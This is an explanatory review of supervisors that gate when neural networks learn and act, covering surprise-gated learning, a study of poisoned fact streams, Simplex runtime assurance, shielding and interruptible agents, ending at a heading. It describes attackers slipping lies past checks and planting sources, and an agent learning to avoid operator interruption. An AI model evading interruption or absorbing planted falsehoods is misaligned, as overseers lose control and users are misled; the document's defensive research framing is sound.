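The simplest case is a single neuron that learns to tell which of two overlapping groups a number x comes from. Its output is x · w · (1 + g), so the control signal g amplifies the weight w, which also changes how fast w learns. Control carries a penalty of βg², so doubling g quadruples the penalty. The best g is large at the start and shrinks as learning proceeds. Early on, performance minus this penalty is lower than it would be without control, but the neuron learns faster, and its higher performance later more than makes up for the early loss.

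Whether control is worthwhile depends on how heavily future gains are discounted. Suppose control takes away 3 units of value now and adds 1 unit in each of the next five periods. Without discounting, the net gain is 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the five later units are worth about 3.7 today, so the net gain is 0.7. With γ = 0.7, they are worth only 1.9, and control produces a net loss of 1.1. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues find that a higher γ calls for more control in their model, and also when g sets the learning rate of a larger network.

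Noise, by contrast, reduces how much control is worth using. The more it makes the two groups overlap, the more errors there are that learning cannot remove. A supervisor that opens the gate whenever errors are high would therefore use the most control when learning can do little to reduce them.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues also used the control signal to distribute effort among three tasks, each involving telling two handwritten digits apart. The best plan put most effort into the easiest pair (0 and 1) early on and shifted towards the harder pairs later. It never dropped a pair completely, possibly because the network would have started to forget it. In another experiment, the task changed every 1,800 steps, and the best control signal rose shortly before each change, which reduced the jump in errors.

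The method can plan ahead like this only because the whole schedule is known in advance. It simulates the whole training run, adjusts g, and repeats until V stops improving. This is feasible for the linear networks that Carrasco-Davis and colleagues mostly use, because known equations describe their average course of learning. A supervisor of a large network has only one run and no such equations. Its interventions also have drawbacks that are hard to include in C, such as having to retest a deployed model after every change. During the run, it must also judge from its telemetry whether a high error is something the network can learn from or just noise.

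## Which signals should allow a model to learn

A supervisor that has to tell useful errors from noise could start with surprise, which a language model computes anyway. For a text y of T tokens that follows a prompt x, the usual measure is the average negative log-probability per token:

s = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Surprise is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.1 nats, and a token given 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Surprise is also the loss in next-word training, so measuring it takes only one pass of the text through the model.

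### The case for surprise

Large datasets are repetitive. Once a model predicts a sentence well, the loss is near zero and the gradient is small, so another update on that sentence changes almost nothing. A surprising sentence produces a large gradient, so the model should learn more from it per update. A gate that opens on surprise also closes without an extra rule, because surprise falls as the model learns. *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026) compares this to the orienting response, an animal's reaction to a new stimulus, which fades as the stimulus becomes familiar.

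*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to reduce catastrophic forgetting. It is a form of replay, in which the training program keeps a small buffer of old examples and mixes them into the training on each new task. Replay methods usually fill the buffer at random, but SuRe fills it with the most surprising sequences from each task, on the grounds that these are rare and easy to forget. Hazard and colleagues also argue that because these sequences have large gradients, a small buffer of them can reproduce much of the old tasks' influence on the weights.

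A language model learned fifteen text tasks in sequence, with a buffer holding 2% of the data. Final accuracy was 72.1% when examples were selected for the buffer by surprise, and 69.1% with reservoir sampling, which gives every example the same chance of staying in the buffer. Training on all the tasks at once reached 76.3%. Adding a second set of weights that slowly averaged the first raised accuracy to 75.1% with surprise and 72.5% with reservoir sampling.

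Part of this three-point advantage comes not from surprise but from SuRe's use of task boundaries and equal buffer shares for each task, both of which reservoir sampling lacks. When Hazard and colleagues gave random selection the same equal shares and filled both buffers after each task, the gap shrank. With 300 stored examples, random selection reached 72.3% and surprise 73.0%. With 150 examples, random selection was slightly ahead, and with 1,500, surprise led by about 1.5 points. The benefit of surprise itself is therefore modest, and it depends on how surprise is measured. Scoring only the answer label instead of the whole sequence lowered accuracy to 61.2%, probably because a few unusual classes filled the buffer.

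Surprise had done worse in earlier comparisons. *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?* (2022) found that random and reservoir selection worked best for text classification and question answering. Its explanation is that selecting by surprise picks out hard examples, whereas a random sample is representative of the old tasks.

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) gates a memory instead of the weights. In its system, Surprise-Gated Memory, a frozen network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a small separate predictor reconstructs the full list from a partly hidden one. The predictor's error is the measure of surprise, and the memory stores an image only if that error exceeds a threshold. A periodic "sleep" phase trains a simple classifier on the stored images.

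Mouchon trained a classifier on 1,000 image classes in fifty batches and then tested it on the oldest ones. It scored 84.2% when the memory had stored only surprising images and 83.7% when it had stored everything. With a single run of each, that difference isn't meaningful, but storing only surprising images halved the storage without measurably lowering the score. The choice of what to replay mattered far more. Replaying only the last five batches cut the score to 41.2%, below the 65.8% from a separate run with no replay.

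A second experiment supports measuring novelty outside the model. Mouchon compared ways to distinguish new concepts from those the system had been taught. Each was scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen new concept gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one, where 0.5 is chance. A separate detector that compared each concept with the memory reached 0.966, while the language model's stated confidence reached 0.618. The probability that the model gave to "yes, I know this" did worse than chance, at 0.292, because the model answered yes as confidently for invented concepts as for real ones. The samples were small, with fifteen known and fifteen new concepts in each of eight draws.

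### Noise and timing

The argument for surprise assumes that a surprising example contains something to learn. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving random labels to 10% of the images in several standard datasets, then training a network only on the examples with the highest loss in each batch. Most of the selected examples were mislabelled, and the network did much worse than one trained on randomly chosen examples. A random label stays surprising because no general rule predicts it. The later conference version, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), found that selecting examples by gradient size fails in the same way.

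Mindermann and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the loss that training cannot remove:

reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of a reference model

Reducible loss is the current model's loss on an example minus the loss of a reference model, which is trained beforehand on separate data. If a familiar example has a loss of 0.1 under both models and a mislabelled one has a loss of 5 under both, their reducible loss is 0, so the program skips them. A new but learnable example might have a loss of 3 under the current model and 0.5 under the reference, so its reducible loss is 2.5. Both losses are necessary. When Mindermann and colleagues chose the examples with the lowest reference loss, they avoided the noise but did no better than random selection, because many of those examples were too easy for the network to learn anything from.

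The reference model lets the supervisor pass the information test, but it only helps against random errors. If a false claim also appeared in the reference data, the reference model would predict it, and the claim would look ideal to learn.

Surprise also depends on when an item arrives. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) retracts an earlier report of success with a language model that stored its most surprising tokens exactly. The original tests hid a code in a long text and asked the model to repeat it, but a programming error let the model see the answer. After the correction, the model never repeated the full code.

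One cause of the failure is that the model has not yet adapted to anything at the start of a text, so every token is surprising and the code does not stand out. Other designs that compare surprise with a running threshold could have the same problem. At most 1% of the code's tokens reached the store when it came a tenth of the way into the text, compared with 49–66% when it came halfway through the longer texts. Recall still failed when Swamynathan forced the code into the store, so the gate was not the only fault. The models were very small, with 15.8 million parameters, and were all trained from a single random seed.

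### Adding other signals

A designer can make a surprise gate more cautious by adding a second condition. *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory system for dialogue agents, calculates surprise relative to the memories it has retrieved and multiplies that surprise by a score for how reliable the retrieval was. A low reliability score can postpone an update, but a high score alone cannot trigger one.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter Selection and Update Strength*, go further and leave out surprise about the incoming text. Their controller adapts a language model to a new task without any correct answers for that task. It reads the entropy of the model's predictions (how widely they spread over the possible answers), their likelihood, and the consistency of several sampled answers with one another. A signal counts as improving if it got better in at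 least 40 of the last 50 steps. The controller then multiplies the base learning rate by one of these values:

- 1.3 if entropy fell and likelihood rose
- 0.7 if only one of those happened and consistency also improved
- 0.1 in all other cases

Replacing the controller with a fixed learning rate cut accuracy from 78.01% to 76.12% on ten unseen tasks, and from 85.37% to 83.94% on altered inputs from familiar tasks. Simpler versions of the controller did slightly worse than the fixed learning rate on both tests. On the unseen tasks, accuracy was 75.91% with entropy alone, 76.02% with consistency alone, and 75.73% with all the signals but no smoothing over time. The controller improved accuracy only when it combined the signals and smoothed them.

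All the signals describe the model's own predictions, so this controller fails the information test. When the model was wrong with at least 90% confidence, Zhang and colleagues found an average multiplier of 0.24, compared with 0.57 for a controller that used confidence alone. Combining the signals slows learning from confident mistakes but cannot stop it, because the multiplier never falls below 0.1.

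### A stream that contains lies

Unlike random labels, a person who wants a model to learn something false favours a particular wrong answer. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, built a stream of claims to test which checks would stop a model from learning such falsehoods. They used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They froze the original weights and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that a program can save, restore or remove.

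The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, such as their birthplaces and professions, which no model could have known. It also contained lies. Half of these were about other facts concerning the invented people, and the other half, the known-fact lies, gave plausible but wrong values for real facts that the model already knew. In most experiments, lies made up 30% of the combined total of new facts and lies. Some runs added 100 legitimate updates, which are known facts that have changed in the imagined world. Every claim appeared twice, and the model received the stream in chunks of 16.

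A learner that accepted every claim with a surprise above 1 nat per token absorbed 99–100% of the lies that contradicted facts it knew, meaning that it preferred the false answer afterwards. It absorbed 68–86% of the lies about invented people, depending on how many lies the stream contained. A model that knows a fact gives the false version a low probability, so the lie is surprising and the learner accepts it.

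To separate the effect of surprise from the effect of training on a poisoned stream, Metales and Grabenheinrich trained a second learner on randomly chosen claims, taking as many from each chunk as the surprise gate would have. About a quarter of the claims each learner trained on were lies, the same share as in the stream. But the surprise learner absorbed 99.5% of the lies about known facts, while the random learner absorbed 88.9%. Selecting by surprise therefore gave no protection overall and was worse than random selection for lies about known facts.

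### Testing for damage after learning

Metales and Grabenheinrich had expected their main protection to be a regression test, which checks whether new learning has damaged old knowledge. After each chunk, the program scored the model on up to 200 known facts unrelated to the claims in the stream. If the model's preference for the true answers had dropped too far, the program restored the previous adapter.

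The regression test slowed learning without filtering out the lies. In one comparison, a simulated judge that was right 70% of the time also had to approve each claim. Adding the test reduced the share of lies absorbed from 31% to 20%, but the share of new facts learned fell from 67% to 40%. Lies made up almost the same proportion of the claims the model trained on (14.7% with the test and 15.3% without). Metales and Grabenheinrich point out that a lower learning rate would have had much the same effect.

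The test failed because a lie about one fact barely affects the answers to unrelated questions. When the test found damage, it could not identify which claim was responsible, so the program discarded true and false claims together. A test built from facts closely related to each new claim might work better, but nobody has tried it in this setting.

### Comparing a claim with the original model

The next check compares the claim with what the model believed before the stream began. The program asks the original model for its own answer ŷ and calculates the gap

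g = s(claim) − s(ŷ)

where both surprises come from the original model. If g is 6 or more, the gate holds the claim back.

Suppose a claim says that a well-known company has its headquarters in Oslo, but the original model gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.9 and "Oslo" 0.001, with each city a single token. The surprise of the claim is −ln 0.001 = 6.9 nats, far above the 1 nat needed to make it a candidate for learning. The surprise of the model's own answer is 0.1, so the gap between the two is 6.8. The gate's threshold is 6, which blocks a claim when the model's own answer is at least 400 times as probable as the claimed one, so this claim is blocked. If the model had given "Oslo" a probability of 0.01, the surprise would be 4.6 and the gap 4.5, and the claim would pass to the next check.

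This calculation gives the same numbers whether or not the company really moved its headquarters to Oslo last month. In the smallest model, the gap therefore did little to separate lies about known facts from legitimate updates (AUC 0.53, close to chance), though it separated the same lies from true new facts with an AUC of 0.83. It held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates. It also failed to detect lies about invented people (AUC 0.49), because the model had no earlier belief for them to contradict.

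A simpler measure, the original model's confidence in its own answer, worked about as well. Calculated without using the claim, it separated known-fact lies from new facts with an AUC of 0.84 in the smallest model. Both measures mainly detect that a claim concerns something the model already knows. The gap is still useful in practice. It reduced the known-fact lies absorbed to 24% without a judge, and cut calls to the judge by 43% when placed before one. However, an attacker who can run the original model can get around it by submitting only lies with a gap below 6. About 23% of the known-fact lies had a gap that small.

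In a pilot, Metales and Grabenheinrich calculated the gap using the model as it learned, and the gate held back 46% of true claims because the adapter became overconfident in patterns it had just learned. Suppose the original model's top guess for an invented woman's job is "teacher", with a probability of 0.2, and it gives the true answer, "nurse", 0.005. The gap is ln(0.2/0.005) = 3.7, and the claim passes. After a run of claims about engineers, the updated model might give "engineer" a probability of 0.95 and "nurse" 0.001. The gap is then 6.9, and the gate blocks the true claim only because of the claims just before it.

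The original model cannot pick up such habits because its weights never change. Metales and Grabenheinrich report that using it as the reference removed the problem, although the gap still blocked 27% of true new facts in a later test. Users also cannot shift a fixed reference by feeding the model claims.

The drawback is that the reference stays fixed when facts change. If the model learned something false in its original training, the gate tends to block the correction. After the model learns a legitimate update, the outdated value becomes surprising to it, but that value is still the original model's answer. A claim that repeats the outdated value therefore has a gap of zero and passes both checks.

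### Safety and coverage of a judge

None of the checks so far uses information about whether a claim is true. A judge can add that information, from its own knowledge or from a source. With a perfect judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned 86% of the new facts, compared with 80% when surprise was the only signal, and it also kept more of its old knowledge. When Metales and Grabenheinrich used simulated judges that were right 60–90% of the time, the model absorbed nearly every lie the judge approved and very few others.

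The simulated judges were equally likely to approve a lie and to reject a truth. Real judges made very different errors, so Metales and Grabenheinrich measure two properties separately. Safety concerns the share of lies that a verifier accepts, which should be low, and coverage the share of truths that it accepts, which should be high. They tested two language models as judges on a stream in which half the claims had a trusted source:

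| Type of claim | Accepted by phi4 (14 billion parameters) | Accepted by Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Known-fact lies | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lies about invented people | 0.5% | 0% |
| New truths with a source | 99% | 65% |
| New truths without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate updates with a source | 30% | 40% |

Both judges were safe, but they rejected every new truth that came without a source. They also rejected most of the legitimate updates, even though the prompt included the source and a statement that it was correct. The weaker judge was the stricter of the two. A third judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, behaved similarly in an earlier test. It approved about 1% of the lies but rejected almost all the true claims it could not check, so the model learned only 51% of the new facts.

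A single accuracy figure would hide this pattern. A judge that rejects everything is perfectly safe but has no coverage, and it would still score well on accuracy if most of the claims in the stream were lies. Measuring safety on ordinary claims is also not enough, because an attacker will look for lies that the judge accepts, and these could include the ones that passed the gap check. Known-fact lies chosen to pass that check got through both the gap and phi4 in 11.5% of cases, compared with 2.6% for all known-fact lies.

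### Letting evidence overrule the checks

The gap check and the judges both tend to block legitimate updates, so Metales and Grabenheinrich added an evidence route. If the gap check holds back a claim but a trusted source states the same value, the model learns the claim without a check by the judge. The table gives results for the smallest model, with a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time and sources for half the claims. Each row adds one check to those above it.

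| Checks in use | Known-fact lies absorbed | Legitimate updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise only | over 99% | 99% | 77% | 257 |
| Judge | 18% | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| Gap | 7% | 24% | 60% | 32 |
| Evidence route | 9% | 62% | 72% | 24 |

The gap check cut the lies but blocked most of the updates. The evidence route recovered many of those updates, and when every claim had a source, the model learned 98% of the updates. With the two real judges from the previous table, the route also lowered the lies per 1,000 learned claims, from 23 to 9 with phi4 and from 21 to 5 with Llama 3.2.

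No lie entered through the evidence route in these runs because, by design, no lie had a matching source. Metales and Grabenheinrich then dropped that assumption. When an attacker planted sources for 10% of the known-fact lies, the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims rose from 23 to 35. With sources planted for 30% of them, it reached 65, compared with 41 for the judge alone in the same runs, so lies were getting around the judge through the evidence route. Honest but outdated sources let in no lies, but when 30% of the sourced updates had an outdated source, the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%.

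The evidence route passes the information test, which surprise and the gap fail, but outside information only helps if the attacker cannot write it. How to learn a true, new claim that has no source remains unsolved. The judges reject such a claim, and the original model contains no information that would confirm or contradict it. Metales and Grabenheinrich propose, but do not implement, keeping such claims in an erasable memory until enough independent sources confirm them.

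These results come from one preprint by the company caaise, and the largest model tested has 3 billion parameters. Doubling the size from 1.5 to 3 billion did not make the gap more accurate, but this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. The claims were single short facts, not instructions, opinions or long documents, and none of the attackers tried to fool the judge directly. The researchers chose the threshold of 6 on a sample of only 30 claims, though they kept it fixed in later tests on fresh data and on the other two models. They did not measure the effort needed to review the claims that the gate held back. The finding that surprise favours lies about known facts is the least likely to depend on these details, because it follows from the definition of surprise.

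### Keeping what passes the gate

Even a correct decision to learn a fact does not ensure that the model can use it later. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one at a time. They either repeated the same statement of each fact in two formats or used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After training on the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples.

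Another experiment varied the training for an early fact and for the ten facts that followed it. Changing how the early fact was taught made no clear difference to the model's accuracy on it, but using varied examples for the later facts raised that accuracy by 37.6 percentage points. Whether a model retains a fact therefore depends largely on how it learns other facts afterwards, which a gate that evaluates each claim separately does not control.

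O'Neill and colleagues also found that a forgotten fact leaves a trace. They looked at 54 cases in which the model, trained on repeated statements, failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the statement still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. A surprise gate might therefore stay shut on a fact that the model needs to learn again, because the statement would still be fairly unsurprising.

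## Fixed rules that decide when a network may act

Shutting a learning gate does not make a network safe, because the network can still act on what it has already learned. If it drives a car or runs commands on a company's servers, preventing harm also requires an action gate. Engineers built such gates long before neural networks became common because, as with neural networks, nobody can prove beforehand that complicated software or human operators will always act safely. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. Engineers cannot verify what the patient will do, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

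### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the best-known general design, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow program always sorts correctly, and also has a much faster program that is too complicated to verify. The fast program may rearrange the items in the list but not add, delete or change any. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting. The final list is therefore always correct, even when the fast program fails.

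A car or an aircraft rarely allows such a check, because nobody can tell from a single steering command whether it is the right one. Simplex instead checks whether a rescue would still be possible afterwards. The rescuer is the fallback controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified. The states from which it can keep the system safe indefinitely form the recoverable set. At each time step:

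1. The network proposes an action.
2. The switch, which is the supervisor in this design, predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If that state lies in the recoverable set, the action goes ahead.
4. If it does not, the switch blocks the action and the fallback controller takes over.

If the system starts in the recoverable set, it never leaves, because every action that passes the switch keeps it there, and so does the fallback controller. This holds for any network, even one that is badly trained or malicious. The network can still make poor choices, since the switch blocks only actions that would take the system out of the recoverable set.

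Engineers use the name runtime assurance for this and other methods that check and correct commands while a system is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish two sets of states that are easy to confuse. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. The safe set is the part of it from which the system can go on obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but it can't stop in time and is therefore outside the safe set. For a car with a gap d to the wall, a speed v and a braking deceleration b, the two conditions are

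constraint set: d ≥ 0

safe set: d ≥ v² / 2b

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the safety proof when they change the main controller. This is useful for networks that keep learning after release, because a proof about the switch and the fallback controller still holds after any update to the network, even though earlier test results for the network no longer apply. The proof covers only safety, however, so the updated network may still do its job worse than before.

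Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

### Calculating the switching point

Suppose a network drives a car at a steady 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the switch checks the car every 0.1 seconds. Braking from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, and the car travels another 2 metres between checks, so the switch must act at the first check where the gap is below 42 metres.

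That rule is too late, because the network controls the car until the next check. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the car travels 2.015 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s. Braking from the new speed takes 20.3²/10 = 41.209 metres. The switch must therefore act at any gap below

2.015 + 41.209 ≈ 43.2 metres

Under the 40-metre rule, a car 41 metres from an obstacle would pass the check and accelerate for one step. Even if it then braked fully, it would hit the obstacle at about 4.7 m/s.

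The switch can apply this margin in two ways. One is to shrink the recoverable set in advance by the most that the state can change in a single step, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a common technique. The switch then acts below 43.2 metres whatever the network proposes. The other way, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses, is to predict the next state from the action that the network has actually proposed. In the braking example, the necessary gap then depends on that action:

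| Proposed action for the next 0.1 s | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Braking distance from that speed | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 2.02 m | 20.3 m/s | 41.21 m | 43.2 m |
| Hold the speed | 2.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 40.00 m | 42.0 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 1.98 m | 19.5 m/s | 38.03 m | 40.0 m |

Checking the proposed action interferes less with a network that is already slowing down, but it requires a prediction at every step. A longer time between checks also requires a larger gap. If the switch ran only every half second, the car could cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 m/s before the next check, and the necessary gap would grow to 56.6 metres.

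### Returning control to the network

In the traditional version of Simplex, the fallback controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). This is safe but wasteful if the network made only one mistake. However, if the network regains control as soon as the system is back inside the recoverable set, it may repeat the mistake, and the two controllers may alternate rapidly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* therefore sets a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback controller stays in charge so that the system can stabilise. The dwell time is comparable to Ran's refractory period, which applies to learning rather than action.

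Phan and colleagues also retrain the network after a takeover to make it less likely to propose the same unsafe action again. They tried this on a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas controller.

Some designs correct the network's action instead of replacing it. A safety filter looks for the permitted action that is closest to the one proposed:

u_act = the safe action u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖

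Here u_des is the network's desired action and u_act is the one that takes effect. If the network requests an acceleration of 3 m/s² but the gap allows only 1 m/s², the filter passes on 1 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues say the newer filters change the action smoothly and interfere as little as possible. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), however, lists chattering (rapid switching back and forth) as a weakness of safety filters and adds that designs which blend two controllers are hard to certify. Calculating all the states a system could reach is also possible but takes a lot of computing power. The paper presents Simplex as the better choice where computing power is scarce and decisions have to be quick.

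Simplex requires a proof that the fallback controller is safe. A simple controller is easier to verify but can recover from fewer states, so the switch has to intervene earlier. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this proof by checking plans during operation. In the car, such a supervisor would always store a complete plan that ends with the car at rest. It would let the network act only if the fallback controller could produce another such plan for the next state and a program confirmed that the new plan was safe. Otherwise the car would carry out the stored plan. The fallback controller can then be a neural network too, because an unsafe plan fails the check. Mehmood and colleagues proved the design safe and applied it to neural controllers that keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding but occasionally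 issued unsafe commands.

A system can remain recoverable without any guarantee of how soon it will recover. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing fallback designs for setting no deadline by which the system must return to a safe course.

### Errors in the physical model

All these calculations depend on a model of the physical system. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a switch that acts at 43.2 metres acts too late. After one step of acceleration, the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The program would have run as designed, and the proof would still be valid for a dry road.

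*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the system's motion departs from the model. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the fallback controller takes over, even when the system is well inside the recoverable set. The fallback controller tolerates a limited departure from the model, but the designers have to know that limit in advance. They also assume that the sensors and actuators (the parts that carry out commands, such as brakes) keep working. The guarantee covers more situations as a result, but someone still has to check these conditions outside the proof.

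### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The best-documented action gate of this kind in use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which guards human pilots rather than neural networks. It went into service on American F-16 fighters in 2014. It runs in the background, and if it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

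Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called three times over the radio for him to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

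*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that the system (Auto GCAS) has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Three quarters of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The F-35 received the technology in 2019. The count of saves is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't account for the effects of any unnecessary interventions.

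The success of Auto GCAS carries over to neural networks only in part. The switch does not depend on who or what is flying, so the same design could guard a network. But Auto GCAS intervenes very rarely because it waits until the last moment and trained pilots seldom head for the ground. A network that constantly flew close to the limit would trigger it far more often and test parts of the design that pilots rarely do. Pilots can also override the system, according to the trade publication Defence Blog. That is reasonable for trained people, who may have information the system lacks, but a supervisor that its network could switch off would fail the override test.

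### Shielding in reinforcement learning

Action gates are useful even before a reinforcement learning system goes into service, because a network that learns by trial and error may try unsafe actions during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, adds a supervisor called a shield to the training loop. The shield can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the learner and replace only the unsafe actions it chooses.

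Building a shield requires a safety property, such as "the tank never overflows", and a model of how the environment can respond to each action. The program that builds the shield treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that never violates the property, whatever the environment does. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is safe.

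To illustrate the calculation, suppose a water tank must always hold between 1 and 9 litres. An open valve raises the level by 1 or 2 litres per step, a closed valve lowers it by 1 or 2, and each command takes effect one step late.

1. The program lists every combination of water level and valve position that is within the limits.
2. It removes the combinations that could break a limit in this step. With 8 litres and an open valve, the level may rise to 10 before any command takes effect, so this state has to go, although 8 litres is a legal level.
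3. It removes any other state in which every command could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. In this tank, the first removal is enough.
4. For each remaining state, it records the commands that cannot lead to a removed state.

At 5 litres with the valve open, the shield permits both "open" and "close". At 6 litres it permits only "close", because "open" could lead to 8 litres with the valve still open. During training, the shield only looks up which actions are permitted.

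The guarantee requires a model that includes everything the environment can do. If the model leaves out a burst pipe that adds 3 litres in one step, the tank may overflow even though the shield works as designed. The guarantee also requires a correct reading of the water level, a safe starting state, and a property that covers the harm people care about, since a shield against overflowing doesn't prevent scalding.

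Writing the model by hand used to be a serious obstacle. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates it automatically for small grid worlds and computes the shield once, before training begins. In one of these worlds, an agent crosses a slippery floor next to lava. Because slipping is random, the tool calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava, and the user sets a threshold for the risk the shield allows. In another, an adversary tries to catch the agent, and the shield allows for the worst moves the adversary could make. The agent can then concentrate on its task without learning to avoid the adversary. The paper describes this as an advantage, but an agent that never learned avoidance may be helpless if someone removes the shield or the model behind it is wrong.

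### How blocking changes what a network learns

A supervisor that stops a learning agent also changes the agent's experience, so the agent may learn to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), they proved that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property, while Sarsa, a close relative, needs a small change.

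Both methods estimate Q(s,a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, which brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent takes next

Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action in the next situation, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, including any that an operator makes it take.

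Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor or a detour. In the corridor, carrying on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 2. The detour is worth 8. An operator in the corridor makes the robot turn back half of the time. With no discounting and no reward for the step into the corridor, Q-learning assigns entering it a value of 10, the value of the better action, so the robot keeps using the corridor despite the interruptions. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually takes, which gives (10 + 2)/2 = 6. This is less than 8, so the robot learns to take the detour and never meets the operator, even though nobody rewarded it for avoiding supervision.

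The remedy for Sarsa is to update with the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it. The estimate for the corridor then returns to 10.

The protection also depends on how the supervisor records its interventions. If the robot chose "carry on" and the gate replaced this with "turn back", the training data should record "turn back". If the program instead stored "carry on" with the outcome of turning back, the value of "carry on" would fall to 6, and even Q-learning would send the robot on the detour. A designer could also shut the learning gate for every step that an interruption affects, but the robot would then learn less from the situations in which the supervisor intervened.

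The proof applies to agents that estimate values by trial and error and keep trying all their actions. Developers often train language models with policy gradients instead. These methods resemble Sarsa more than Q-learning because they use the rewards that actually followed. If blocked actions lower the model's score in training, it will learn to get fewer actions blocked. It may do this by acting more safely, but the score alone does not ensure that it will. Composer's reward similarly led it to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

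### Written rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that read files, run commands or send data. Simplex and shielding both rely on a model that predicts the result of an action, but no such model exists for what a command may do to a company's systems. There is usually no fallback controller either, so the supervisor can block a call but has no verified way to finish the task.

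Designers have also used fixed rules without formal proofs. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small programming language for writing rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment above a set limit, the user has to confirm it first. The paper applies the language to agents that run code, robots and self-driving cars. Anyone who can read a rule can predict what it will do, and the agent cannot get an exception by arguing for one. However, a rule only covers cases that its writer foresaw, and its condition has to be something a program can measure, such as the size of a payment. Whether the user would have wanted the payment is harder to measure.

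### Classifiers that approve or block actions

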